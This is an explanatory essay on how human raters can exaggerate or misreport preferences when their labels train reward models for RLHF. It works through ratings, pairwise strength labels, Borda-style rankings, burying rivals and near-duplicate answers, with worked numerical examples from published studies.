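Raters in online marketplaces often have a reason to inflate their scores. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden studied a labour market where clients rate freelancers after each job. Public scores rose over the years until most were close to the maximum. Clients also gave private feedback that freelancers couldn't see, and it didn't show the same improvement, which suggests that better work doesn't fully explain the rise. When the platform began to show future clients a summary of the private scores, those started to rise too.

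The clients knew that a freelancer could lose work over a low score, and they wanted to avoid doing that harm. They were not trying to move an average towards their own view. The pressure to rate generously grows as high scores become common, because once most freelancers have five stars, a four looks like a complaint. Raters have less reason to worry about harming a chatbot, so this motive probably matters little in annotation. It could matter more if raters knew that their scores affected the pay of a human support agent who had used AI to write the answer.

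Sellers have a more direct motive to inflate their ratings. *Suspicious Perfection* (Nguyen, 2026) summarises field studies of fake reviews. In one, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier compared reviews of the same kinds of hotel on different websites. The results suggested that independent, single-property hotels, which have the most to gain from faking, posted more fake praise for themselves and more fake criticism of nearby competitors. In another, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio found that bought reviews on Amazon temporarily raised products' ratings and also increased sales.

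Nguyen mathematically models what happens when a platform rewards sellers for a top rating. Sellers can pay to raise the rating that buyers see, and some can do so more cheaply than others. The model assumes that good and bad sellers who start with the same honest rating are equally likely to pay. Suppose there are 1,000 sellers, half of them good, and a large bonus for five stars leads 80% of those rated 4.5 and 90% of those rated 4.9 to buy a five-star rating.

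| Rating shown | Sellers before the bonus | Share good | Sellers after the bonus | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 400 | 25% | 80 | 25% |
| 4.9 | 400 | 60% | 40 | 60% |
| 5.0 | 200 | 80% | 880 | 52% |

After the bonus, a 4.9 rating is a better sign than a 5.0, but hardly any sellers have a 4.9. Buyers who understand the scheme will discount the top rating correctly, but they still can't tell which of the 880 sellers earned it. Nguyen proves that once the bonus is large enough that sellers either cheat all the way to the top rating or don't cheat at all, raising it further makes the ratings less informative. Similarly, a developer who knows that raters inflate their scores can correct the mean by subtracting the average inflation, but this doesn't restore distinctions that the raters have erased.

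### Annotators who contradict themselves

Annotation data can also contain extreme and misleading scores when nobody is trying to influence the result. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had scored the same or nearly the same material more than once. They used two datasets with 100-point scales, PRISM (ratings of chatbot answers) and PluriHarms (ratings of how harmful a prompt is).

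One PRISM annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user said "Hello" and a chatbot replied with a standard greeting. A PluriHarms annotator gave 100 to one request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another that differed only in wording. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points about 29% of the time. With so few pairs, this figure may not hold for other prompts.

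Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. According to the paper's summary, this filtering also moved mean ratings by more than 13 points, but in the analysis, 13.19 points is the gap between the more consistent half of annotators and the less consistent half. If both halves rated equally many prompts, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

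Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these contradictions as a measurement problem. Some annotators have no real opinion about a greeting but must enter a number anyway. Others form an opinion on the spot, and a change of wording draws their attention to something else. Strategic scoring is a poor explanation, because a rater who wanted to promote an answer would push its score in the same direction each time rather than give it 10 on one occasion and 100 on another.

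The less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful on average. At least part of that gap may come from how they used the scale rather than from an agenda. Someone who scores nearly every dangerous prompt between 90 and 100 has much less room to contradict themselves than someone who uses the middle of the scale.

Consistency checks would also miss a strategic rater. Suppose an annotator wants fewer refusals and gives every borderline prompt a 0 for harm. These scores are perfectly consistent, so the annotator would pass the check, and removing less consistent raters would increase the annotator's influence on the mean.

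### The habit of choosing the ends

Some people choose the ends of a scale whatever the question, a habit survey researchers call extreme response style. They aren't trying to influence the result, but a single rating from them looks the same as one driven by strong feeling or strategy. Others avoid the ends. In the 2012 French experiment, only 3% of grades on the 0–20 scale were a 20. French schools use the same scale, and voters may have picked up their teachers' reluctance to give top grades.

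Researchers measure this response style by asking about many unrelated subjects and counting how often a person picks an endpoint. Someone who answers questions about food, traffic and music with only 1s and 5s probably doesn't feel strongly about all three. Dividing each person's scores by their standard deviation reduces the effect of the style, but only if raters judge similar material. A rater whose batch happened to include one excellent answer and one dangerous one would have good reason to use both ends of the scale, and rescaling would wrongly shrink the difference.

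Reference examples avoid that problem. A developer can ask every rater to score the same weak, adequate and strong answers, then compare their other scores with those. If the first rater gives the strong answer a 4 and the second gives it a 5, the first rater's 4 and the second's 5 mean the same thing. With enough ratings from each rater, statistical models can do something similar by estimating each rater's cut-offs between scores.

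These corrections work because a habit affects all of a person's scores. But strategic raters can score the reference answers honestly and save their 1s and 5s for the subjects they want to influence, so the corrections leave their exaggeration in place.

Ghafouri and colleagues didn't vary what annotators stood to gain, so their data can't show how many would exaggerate on purpose. To test this, a developer could recruit people who will use the finished model, give them all the same answers to score, and tell a random half that their scores will shape the model and the other half that their scores are for research only. If the first group's scores were more extreme, especially on contested subjects, deliberate exaggeration would be the likely cause, although people might also take more care when their scores count. Telling some of the first group that the developer will use the median instead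 of the mean would help separate these explanations, because care should matter under either rule, while raters gain much less by exaggerating under a median.

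## Pairwise comparisons and strength labels

A rater who compares two answers can only report "A is better" or "B is better", so there is no number to inflate. But a reward model estimates the strength of a preference from how often raters choose one answer over another, so a rater who judges many similar pairs can still exaggerate by choosing more consistently than their real opinion warrants. Many developers also ask raters how much better the chosen answer is, and raters can inflate these strength labels directly.

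### How far one label can move a reward model

During training, each label pulls the reward model towards agreeing with it. The size of the pull is the slope of the loss. Write d for the model's current reward gap, r(A) − r(B). If a rater chooses A, the Bradley-Terry loss pulls d upwards with a force of

pull = 1 − σ(d)

This is the probability that the model had given to the other choice, so it can never exceed 1. If the rater instead reports the size of the gap and the developer trains on squared error, the force is

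pull = 2 × (reported gap − d)

and it grows with the number reported. Suppose the model currently favours B by 1.

| Report | Pull towards A |
|---|---|
| A is better | 0.73 |
| A is better by 1 | 4 |
| A is better by 10 | 22 |
| A is better by 100 | 202 |

The two losses use different units, so the 0.73 and the 4 aren't directly comparable. But under squared error, a rater who writes 100 instead of 1 multiplies their pull by fifty, while no rater can raise the 0.73. A fixed rating scale also limits the number a rater can write, but a price in dollars has no upper limit.

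The pull of a comparison also shrinks as the model assigns its result a higher probability. Once the model scores A 3 higher than B, another vote for A has a pull of only 0.05.

A bounded pull doesn't guarantee a small effect on the fitted reward gap. If 500 out of 1,000 raters choose A and one more switches to A, the gap rises by 0.004. If 990 choose A and one more switches, it rises by 0.11, because the switch removes one of only ten dissenting votes. A was already ahead in the second case, but the switch makes its lead look larger.

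### Exaggerating by being consistent

Suppose ten raters each judge many similar pairs of answers, one of type A and one of type B. All ten have only slight preferences, so their choices vary. Nine choose B 60% of the time, and the tenth chooses A 60% of the time.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, each of the nine raters has a reward gap of ln(40/60), or −0.405, and the tenth has a gap of +0.405. A developer could estimate each rater's gap separately and average them, which gives −0.324, so B wins.

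Now suppose the tenth rater answers as if they chose A 99% of the time. Their estimated gap becomes ln(99/1), or 4.595, so they appear to care eleven times as much as they do. The average is now

(9 × −0.405 + 4.595) / 10 = +0.095

and A wins, although nine of the ten raters lean towards B. If the developer instead pools all the choices and fits one reward gap to them, B stays ahead.

| | All honest | Tenth rater chooses A 99% of the time |
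|---|---|---|
| A's share of all choices | 42% | 45.9% |
| Gap fitted to the pooled choices | −0.323 | −0.164 |
| Average of the ten separate gaps | −0.324 | +0.095 |

Pooling limits the damage because the tenth rater supplies only a tenth of the choices. Even if they chose A every time, A's share would rise only to 46%. Averaging the separate gaps doesn't limit it, since the logarithm stretches differences near 100%. Moving from 60% to 80% adds about 1 to a rater's gap, while moving from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. A rater who always chooses A has an infinite estimated gap, so a developer using this method has to cap the estimates somehow. In this example, B keeps its lead if the cap is below 3.65, which corresponds to choosing A about 97.5% of the time.

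Pooling does not fully prevent exaggeration from changing the result either. If two of the ten raters secretly favoured A and both answered 99%, A's share would be 51.8%, rather than the 44% that honest answers would give.

Developers might still want to average the separate gaps, because that preserves information about intensity when raters are honest. In the earlier example of 100 users, the pooled choices of twenty enthusiasts for A and eighty users who slightly prefer B split almost evenly. The separate gaps are 5 for each enthusiast and −0.5 for each of the others, so their average correctly favours A by 0.6. This works because averaging the gaps gives more weight to people who choose more consistently, which also lets the tenth rater exploit it.

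The tenth rater may be honest in choosing A every time. If they prefer A in every pair but sometimes pick B by mistake, taking more care would also make them choose A more consistently, and a developer couldn't tell that care from strategy. But choosing A every time is a misreport if they think B is better in 40% of the pairs.

The other nine raters can respond the same way. If all ten always choose the type they lean towards, A's share of the pooled choices falls to 10%, and the tenth rater is much worse off than when everyone was honest. The choices then show only how many raters lean each way, not how strongly. Something similar happens in score voting when strategic voters use only the ends of the scale.

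### When an honest vote is the best vote

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, work out when raters have nothing to gain from exaggerating in comparisons. In their approach, raters vote for one answer on each query (a prompt with two possible answers), and the rule for combining votes ignores how strongly they feel. The rule can take any form, as long as an extra vote for an answer never makes the model less likely to give it and a unanimous vote decides the query.

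Any such rule is strategyproof. A rater's average utility from the finished model is a sum with one term for each query:

(how often the query comes up) × (chance that the model gives A) × (utility of A − utility of B)

plus a constant. A vote on one query changes only the middle factor of that query's term. If the rater prefers A, voting for A can only help, and if they prefer B, voting for B can only help. Honest voting therefore makes every term as large as the rater can make it, and there is no query on which it pays to give something up in order to gain elsewhere.

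Ordinary RLHF on pooled comparisons can belong to this family. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the trained model gives each rater the same average utility as they would get from a lottery in which the developer draws a random rater for each query and follows that rater's choice. In the ten-rater example, the model would give the type A answer 42% of the time. If every rater always votes for the answer they prefer, the lottery depends only on the number of votes on each side, so raters have no way to cast a stronger vote.

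If raters' choices are noisy, the same mathematics leads to the opposite conclusion. The chance that a rater picks A then depends on their utility gap, so they can claim a larger gap by choosing A more often. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this always benefits the rater, and that there is no best report because a slightly larger exaggeration would gain slightly more. The tenth rater, for example, gains from each step between 60% and 100%. Kleine Buening and colleagues had already shown that noisy raters can steer RLHF in this way.

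The guarantee also requires raters' utilities to be linear in the features that the reward model uses, which means raters can't care about a distinction that the model can't represent. Suppose a rater thinks that 60 out of 100 refusals are silly and 40 are sensible, and that each matters equally. If the reward model can tell the two kinds apart, the rater should vote against the 60 and for the 40. But if the model's only feature is whether an answer is a refusal, any vote against a refusal lowers the refusal rate on all 100 prompts. Each percentage point of reduction removes 0.6 silly refusals and 0.4 sensible ones, so the rater gains by voting against the sensible refusals too. Real reward models can separate many such cases, which makes this kind of misreporting less useful but doesn't rule it out.

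Each rater's weight, which is their share of the labels on a query, also must not depend on what raters report, though it can differ from query to query. If the weights are also the same for every query, the result is a random dictatorship, in which one randomly drawn rater decides everything. The proof for noisy choices also assumes the same weights for every query.

Finally, the training queries must match the queries the model receives in use, and the model must choose between two answers with the probabilities that the reward model predicts. Developers often train a model to choose high-scoring answers more often than this, which breaks the equivalence with the lottery. The result also covers only choices between two answers. With three or more, pooled comparisons rank answers by something close to their Borda scores, which raters can manipulate in other ways.

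Ignoring intensity can lower average utility. In the example with 100 users and two answers, the lottery picks A only 20% of the time because 20 users vote for it. Average utility is then 0.104, about half of the 0.20 that A would provide. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from a random dictatorship can be arbitrarily large when a small group cares a great deal and a large majority slightly prefers the opposite.

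They found much smaller losses in data from real people. They fitted linear preferences to choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the last from 2,387 annotators. In all four, the random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable welfare. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences and differed in their strength, so a vote that ignored strength rarely went wrong. These figures come from fitted preferences, though, so they leave out anything people cared about that the chosen features didn't capture.

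### Casting more votes

A rater who can't make a label stronger may still be able to submit more labels. Suppose nine raters each contribute 100 comparisons and choose A 40% of the time, while a tenth contributes 200 and chooses A every time. A then wins with 560 of the 1,100 choices, or 50.9%. If the tenth rater answered honestly, choosing A 60% of the time, they would need to contribute more than 900 comparisons for A to win.

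This breaks the condition that weights must not depend on what raters do. For a random dictatorship, Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that raters still do best by answering honestly even if they don't know their weights, provided the designer fixes them in advance. A developer can fix the weights by assigning everyone the same number of pairs, or by averaging each rater's share of choices for A. With the second method, the tenth rater has the same influence with 200 comparisons as with 100, and A's share stays at 46%.

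Unlike fitted reward gaps, shares can't go above 100%, so nobody can use them to claim a limitless preference. Averaging either one still lets someone gain extra influence by registering under several names.

Raters who choose their own pairs can also gain more influence on one subject by judging little else. Assigning the pairs prevents this, unless raters can skip pairs that don't interest them.

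### Strength labels bring back a number

Strength labels are a partial return to ratings. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds of feedback for NVIDIA. Annotators first rated two answers for helpfulness on a 5-point scale, then marked one as slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3). The signed strength of the preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings. When the ratings were equal, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, so the comparison added some detail that the ratings missed.

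How much a rater gains by exaggerating depends on how the loss uses the label. Meta introduced one method in *Llama 2* (2023), its report on an early family of open chatbots. Annotators marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. The loss includes a margin m, which is larger for stronger labels:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

In one version, the margins were 3, 2, 1 and 0. With a margin of m, the pull on the reward gap d, measured in favour of the chosen answer, is σ(m − d). The pull is still less than 1, but a larger margin keeps it strong at larger gaps. If the model already favours the chosen answer by 1, a plain comparison has a pull of 0.27, and a "significantly better" label has a pull of 0.88.

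Wang and colleagues proposed multiplying the loss by the strength instead:

loss = −m × ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

They say this is equivalent to showing the model the pairs with higher strength labels more often. A rater who always marks the top strength of 3 therefore counts as much as three raters who mark 1.

A third method turns the label into a probability. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give the example of treating "slightly better" as a claim that 75% of people would prefer the answer. The label z is then 0.75 if the rater slightly prefers A, 0.25 if they slightly prefer B, and 1 or 0 for a clear preference. The loss is

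loss = −z × ln σ(d) − (1 − z) × ln σ(−d)

This loss treats the strongest label exactly like a plain comparison and gives weaker labels less weight. A rater who exaggerates can therefore get at most one full vote, but an honest rater who marks "slightly better" gets less than one.

To compare the methods, suppose all ten raters honestly mark "slightly better" each time, which gives a margin of 1 in the Llama 2 loss. Then the tenth rater starts choosing A 99% of the time and marking the top strength, which gives a margin of 3. A positive gap means A wins.

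| Loss | Pull of a top label relative to a "slightly better" label when rewards are equal | Gap when all are honest | Gap when the tenth rater exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 1 | −0.32 | −0.16 |
| Margin | 1.3 | −0.59 | −0.21 |
| Probability | 2 | −0.16 | +0.02 |
| Scaled | 3 | −0.32 | +0.19 |

The tenth rater clearly reverses the result with the scaled loss and barely reverses it with the probability loss. With the margin loss, B stays ahead, because a larger margin can't raise any label's pull above 1, and a "slightly better" label already has a pull of 0.73 when the two rewards are equal.

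The margin loss is more vulnerable when all raters exaggerate together. If 60% of raters choose A and every rater marks the top strength, the fitted gap is 2.3, compared with 0.4 from plain comparisons. The scaled loss still gives 0.4, because tripling every weight doesn't change which gap fits best. Meta's researchers saw a related effect even with ordinary annotators, in which the margin pushed the reward model's scores towards two extremes. This concerned them because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes.

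An appendix to *HelpSteer2-Preference* argues that the scaled loss should be more robust to annotation errors, because annotators make more mistakes when their preference is slight and the loss gives those labels less weight. This is reasonable for honest mistakes, but a rater who exaggerates attaches the top label to slight preferences, and the scaled loss then gives the least reliable judgments the most weight.

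### How developers keep strength labels in check

NVIDIA's instructions tied each label to something a reviewer could check. Annotators were to mark "slightly better" only if the two answers were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well. "Much better" was for cases such as a correct answer against an incorrect one. Annotators also had to justify their choice in writing, so anyone who falsely marked "much better" would have to give a false reason too. These safeguards work better for factual questions than for matters of taste or values, where nobody can show that a rater's strong feeling is wrong.

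Wang and colleagues also discarded outlying labels. Three to five annotators judged most pairs, and the team averaged the three most similar labels and rounded the result. They dropped the pair if those three labels were more than two points apart, or if the rounded average was 0. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 in the raw labels to 0.88 after all the filtering. Some rise was inevitable because the filter removes disagreement by design. There is better evidence that the filtering helped: a reward model trained on the filtered data scored 93.7% on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models score the better of two answers higher. The score was 92.7% without the filter for widely spread labels, and 92.3% with every annotator's label included.

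The filter also limits the influence of strategic raters if there are enough other annotators. If four annotators mark 1 and a fifth marks 3, the 3 has no effect. But with only three annotators, labels of 1, 1 and 3 average 1.67, which rounds to 2, so one person has doubled the pair's weight in the scaled loss. One person can also get a pair removed from the data, for example by marking 3 in favour of one answer when the other two annotators mark 2 in favour of the other, which puts the labels five points apart.

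Meta later used a simpler rule. According to Liu and colleagues, it trained Llama 3 on pairs marked "significantly better" or "better", treated the two labels as the same and discarded pairs with weaker labels. Under this rule, a rater gains nothing by claiming "significantly better" instead of "better", but a rater with a slight preference has to overstate it by one level for it to count.

### Do strength labels make reward models more accurate?

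The gains from strength labels have been small when people supplied them and larger when researchers simulated them.

| Study and method | Source of labels | Gain over plain comparisons, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2*, smaller margins | Annotators | 0.5 |
| *Llama 2*, larger margins | Annotators | 0.4 |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference*, margin | Annotators | 0.0 |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference*, scaled | Annotators | 1.2 |
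| Liu and colleagues, five levels, Llama model | Simulation | 4.3 |
| Liu and colleagues, five levels, Gemma model | Simulation | 3.5 |

The *Llama 2* figures are for the helpfulness reward model on Meta's own test pairs, where plain comparisons gave 62.5% accuracy. The larger margins helped most when the annotator had marked one answer as significantly better, raising accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7%. On pairs with a negligible difference, accuracy fell slightly, from 54.5% to 54.3%. That might be worthwhile, since mistakes matter more when the difference is clear.

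The other rows use RewardBench. Wang and colleagues trained their models on fewer than 7,000 pairs. Plain comparisons scored 91.5%, and the scaled loss scored higher. When they started from a model already trained on helpfulness ratings, the scaled loss was again ahead, 93.7% to 92.7%. But they reported no repeated runs and chose which version of each model to report by its RewardBench score, so differences of a point are hard to interpret.

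The advantage almost disappeared when the team trained chatbots directly on the pairs with DPO. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, plain comparisons gave 8.66, the margin version 8.58 and the scaled version 8.74. On Arena-Hard, the three versions differed by at most 0.3 points, far less than the margin of error.

Liu and colleagues got larger gains in a best case. They used a strong reward model to estimate the probability that one answer was better in each of 80,000 existing pairs, then turned that probability into labels with different levels of detail. If the probability was 80%, the five-level label was always 0.8, while the plain label was wrong one time in five. Much of the benefit therefore came from removing noise. On RewardBench, accuracy for a small Llama model rose from 76.7% with plain labels to 80.2% with three levels and 81.0% with five, and a small Gemma model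 improved from 82.4% to 85.8%. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point for each model.

These simulated labels also met the theory's one condition, that the average label equals the share of people who prefer the answer. Under that condition, Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels have the same average as plain ones but vary less, which gives a better guarantee of accuracy on new data. Exaggeration breaks the condition. If 75% of people prefer A but every rater rounds 0.75 up to 1, the reward model learns that the preference is unanimous.

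Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree. A developer could check such a label against a poll, which isn't possible when the label reports a private feeling. But the label would no longer measure how strongly an annotator prefers an answer, because almost everyone might slightly prefer the same one.

### Learning what the labels mean

The margins and weights in these losses are mostly guesses. Nothing in the data shows that "much better" should count three times as much as "slightly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces the guesses with thresholds that the reward model learns along with the rewards. If the thresholds were 0.5, 1.5 and 3, for example, a reward gap of 2 would best match "better", and a gap of 4 would best match "much better". Training adjusts the rewards and the thresholds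 to make the annotators' labels as probable as possible.

For the strongest label, the learned-threshold loss has the same form as the margin loss in *Llama 2*, with the top threshold as the margin. Under the learned-threshold loss, an honest report of a slight preference can also correct an overestimate. If the model predicts a gap of 4 and the annotator marks "slightly better", this loss narrows the gap, whereas the margin loss would widen it further.

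Afsharrad and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the margin, scaled and probability losses on several benchmarks. It predicted the strength of held-out preferences to within one level about 85% of the time. This test is lenient because a prediction of "slightly better" counts as correct when the annotator marked "better".

Learned thresholds also correct for inflation that all raters share. If everyone starts marking one level higher, the thresholds can move down and leave the rewards nearly unchanged, though the model can no longer distinguish the top two levels, which merge. If only one rater exaggerates, that rater still gains, because the same thresholds apply to everyone.

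*ResponseRank* deals with individual raters more directly. It can group comparisons by rater and use only the order of their strengths within each group. A "much better" then means more from a rater who seldom uses that label than from one who uses it constantly. If a rater gives every comparison the top strength, the labels tie and provide no order to learn from. When training keeps those comparisons apart, they have the same effect as comparisons without strength labels. A strategic rater can get around this by saving the top label for the subjects they want to influence and marking everything else as slight.

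In tests with simulated choices and response times, the method matched plain comparisons with only 61–83% of the data. In their language-model experiments, the researchers used agreement between annotators to estimate preference strength. Agreement is harder to fake than a strength label because one rater among many can barely change it. But like a win rate, it measures how widely people share a preference rather than how much they care.

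## Rankings and the Borda count

A ranking records only order, but when a developer fits a reward model to rankings, each answer's position affects its reward. A rater can therefore exaggerate by ranking a rival answer lower than it deserves. The standard reward model combines rankings in nearly the same way as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method that is well known to be vulnerable to this tactic.

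### From a ranking to a reward

For InstructGPT, OpenAI's annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. This was a quick way to collect comparisons, because a ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the reward model overfitted after a single pass when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a ranking together and averaging their losses:

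loss = average over all pairs of −ln σ(r(higher) − r(lower))

Lambert points out that the averaging also stops prompts with more answers from dominating the loss. Without it, a prompt with nine answers would contribute six times as many pairs as a prompt with four.

The Plackett-Luce model uses the whole ranking at once. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. For three answers, the probability of the order A, B, C is

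P(A, B, C) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C)) × e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + e^r(C))

If the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, this probability is 66.5% × 73.1%, or 48.6%. The loss is its negative logarithm, 0.72. With only two answers, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) compared the two methods on simulated robot-arm tasks. An AI judge ranked three, four or five images by how close the robot was to finishing. The researchers trained one reward model on the full rankings and another on the pairs within them, and neither method was clearly better. The paper also cites theoretical work suggesting that Plackett-Luce uses large datasets more efficiently, and a study in which splitting rankings into pairs worked better in practice.

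### Why fitted rewards follow Borda scores

An answer's Borda score is its average share of wins against the other answers. A Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers in order of their Borda scores if it can give every answer its own score and raters compare all pairs equally often. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof.

At the lowest possible loss, the upward and downward pulls on each answer's reward must cancel out. For an answer y, this means that

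average over z of [share of raters who prefer y to z] = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

where z runs over all the answers, and comparing y with itself counts as half a win on both sides. The left side puts answers in the same order as their Borda scores. The right side depends on y only through r(y), and it increases whenever r(y) does. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

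Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Zermelo and note that several later researchers, including Bradley and Terry, rediscovered it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the result to RLHF. They concluded that annotators can gain by misreporting to a reward model, because voters can gain by misreporting under the Borda count.

The theorem holds only approximately for real reward models, because a neural network can't score every answer independently. Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which a simple linear reward model scores an answer below one that every rater considers worse. If some pairs appear more often than others, the average also gives more weight to the answers that a given answer is compared with most often.

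### Burying a rival

The standard way to manipulate a Borda count is to rank the strongest rival to one's favourite last, which voting theorists call burying. Suppose five raters rank three answers, with 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. Three honestly rank them A, B, C, and the other two honestly rank them B, A, C.

The table shows each answer's points and how often a trained model would give that answer. The percentages assume that the model starts with equal probabilities and that the penalty for moving away from its starting point has τ = 1.

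| | Points for A, B, C | How often the model gives A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 8, 7, 0 | 60.0%, 40.0%, 0.0% |
| Two raters bury A | 6, 7, 2 | 37.8%, 51.3%, 10.9% |
| The other three also bury B | 6, 4, 5 | 42.7%, 24.8%, 32.5% |

When the two supporters of B move A to last place, B wins by 7 points to 6. Three of the five raters still prefer A to B, but the reward model scores B 0.31 higher. If the other three then move B to last place, A leads again with 6 points, but C rises to 5. The model would then give C, which all five raters actually like least, almost a third of the time.

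In an election with one winner, B's supporters gain from burying A as long as nobody retaliates. The tactic is riskier with a language model that mixes its answers, because burying A makes C more common as well as B. If the two raters value B at 10 and C at 0, they gain only if they value A at less than about 5. The harder the developer optimises against the reward model, the closer the situation comes to an election with one winner.

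Raters can also bury an answer when they compare answers in pairs. A rater who wants B to beat A can choose C over A, despite thinking A is better, and this lowers A's reward relative to B as well as C. Wojtowicz and colleagues' guarantee that honest voting is best doesn't apply here because it covers only two answers per prompt.

The Plackett-Luce model makes burying more effective in this example. After the two raters bury A, B leads by 0.49 instead of 0.31. The model treats the last answer in a ranking as having lost every round of choices. When all three rewards are equal, first place pulls an answer's reward up by 0.67, second place pulls it up by 0.17, and third place pulls it down by 0.83. Falling from second to third therefore has twice the effect of falling from first to second. The two falls have the same effect when the developer splits rankings into pairs.

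As with ratings, raters gain nothing by exaggerating on a prompt that only they judge. But when the reward model learns a general pattern from many raters' rankings, they again have an incentive to bury a response, ranking it lower than they think it belongs.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, which helps developers find answers that divide raters. They tested it on data that mixed judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into unsafe behaviour. Judging each answer by the low end of its predicted range reduced this to 13.4%. But if raters are strategic, this method could make burying more rewarding. After two raters bury A, it has three first places and two last places, so its low end would be lower than that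 of B, which no one ranked last.

### How position expresses intensity

Ranking C between A and B can be an honest way to show that the gap between A and B is large. Maskin (2024) uses this argument to defend the Borda count in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. Suppose someone's utilities for three answers are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The expected gap between two neighbours in their ranking is 0.25, and the expected gap between first and last is 0.5. Maskin shows that the expected gap between two options is larger when a third is ranked between them, using only the much weaker assumption that an observer has no advance reason to treat the three options differently.

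Maskin's example has 100 voters, of whom 45 prefer A to B and 55 prefer B to A. If everyone ranks C last, B wins the Borda count by 155 points to 145. If the 45 supporters of A rank C second, A wins by 145 to 110. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, so the result violates Kenneth Arrow's condition that the outcome between two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Maskin considers this condition too strict and proposes letting the outcome also depend on how many options each voter places between them. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this weaker condition and several standard ones.

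The developer would also see the second set of ballots if the 45 had really put C last and then buried B. Any rule that uses only the rankings, including the Borda count, must treat an honest strong preference and a buried rival the same way.

Ranking limits how far a rater can exaggerate. With K answers, a rater can separate two of them by at least 1 point and at most K − 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe how this limit also affects honest raters. An answer's Borda score is the average of its percentiles in the raters' orderings, so a rater who finds an answer life-saving and one who finds it slightly better than the rest both put it at the top.

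Raters can exaggerate more when the list is longer. Suppose 20 raters each rank nine answers. Thirteen put A first and B second, seven put B first and A second, and everyone considers the other seven answers worse. A leads by 153 points to 147. If one supporter of B moves A from second place to last, A loses 7 points and B wins by 147 to 146. With three answers instead of nine, A would lose only 1 point each time a supporter of B did this, and all seven would have to do it for B to win.

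Someone can exaggerate how bad answer A is by rating it 0, which leaves the other ratings unchanged. In a ranking, moving A from second place to ninth also lifts seven worse answers by one place each. When there are only two options, a ranking leaves no room to exaggerate. Maskin argues that cardinal rules are much more open to misreporting because people can gain by exaggerating even then.

### Near-duplicate answers

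A language model often produces several versions of the same answer, and adding these to a list can change the result even if every rater is honest.

Suppose three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to A, and the list also contains B′, a copy of B with a spelling mistake. The three honestly rank the answers A, B, B′, and the two rank them B, B′, A. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and B′ gets 2, so B wins. Without the copy, A would have won by 3 points to 2. The totals are the same as when two raters buried A below C, with B′ in place of C.

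Voting theorists call near-identical options clones, and Conitzer and colleagues warn that the Borda count handles them badly. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward fitting has the same problem. They illustrate it with descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini, which also played three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model fitted to the original descriptions gave romance the highest average reward. After the researchers added near-duplicates, art got the highest average reward, although the simulated annotators' tastes hadn't changed.

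Their remedy gives less weight to answers that resemble others. Each answer's weight is the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data, so a near-duplicate mostly takes weight from the answer it copies. In the Paris experiment, the weighted rewards were about the same with and without the near-duplicates.

The weighting can also limit burying. Suppose the seven worse answers in the 20-rater example are paraphrases of one another and together have the same weight as A or B alone. Burying A below all seven then does no more damage than burying it below one answer, and it again takes all seven of B's supporters to bury A. The weighting doesn't limit burying in this way if the seven answers are really different.

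The method depends on how the developer measures similarity. Two answers to a medical question may differ by one word yet recommend different doses, and a measure that treated them as duplicates would understate an important difference. Procaccia and colleagues caution that their experiment covers one constructed case and doesn't show how often near-duplicates cause problems in practice.

### Taking a majority vote on each pair

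A developer with several raters per pair can take a majority vote first and train the reward model only on the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers do this to remove noise. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that the fitted rewards then follow the Copeland rule instead of the Borda count. The Copeland rule orders answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. The proof is the same as for Borda scores, except that every win share is 0 or 1.

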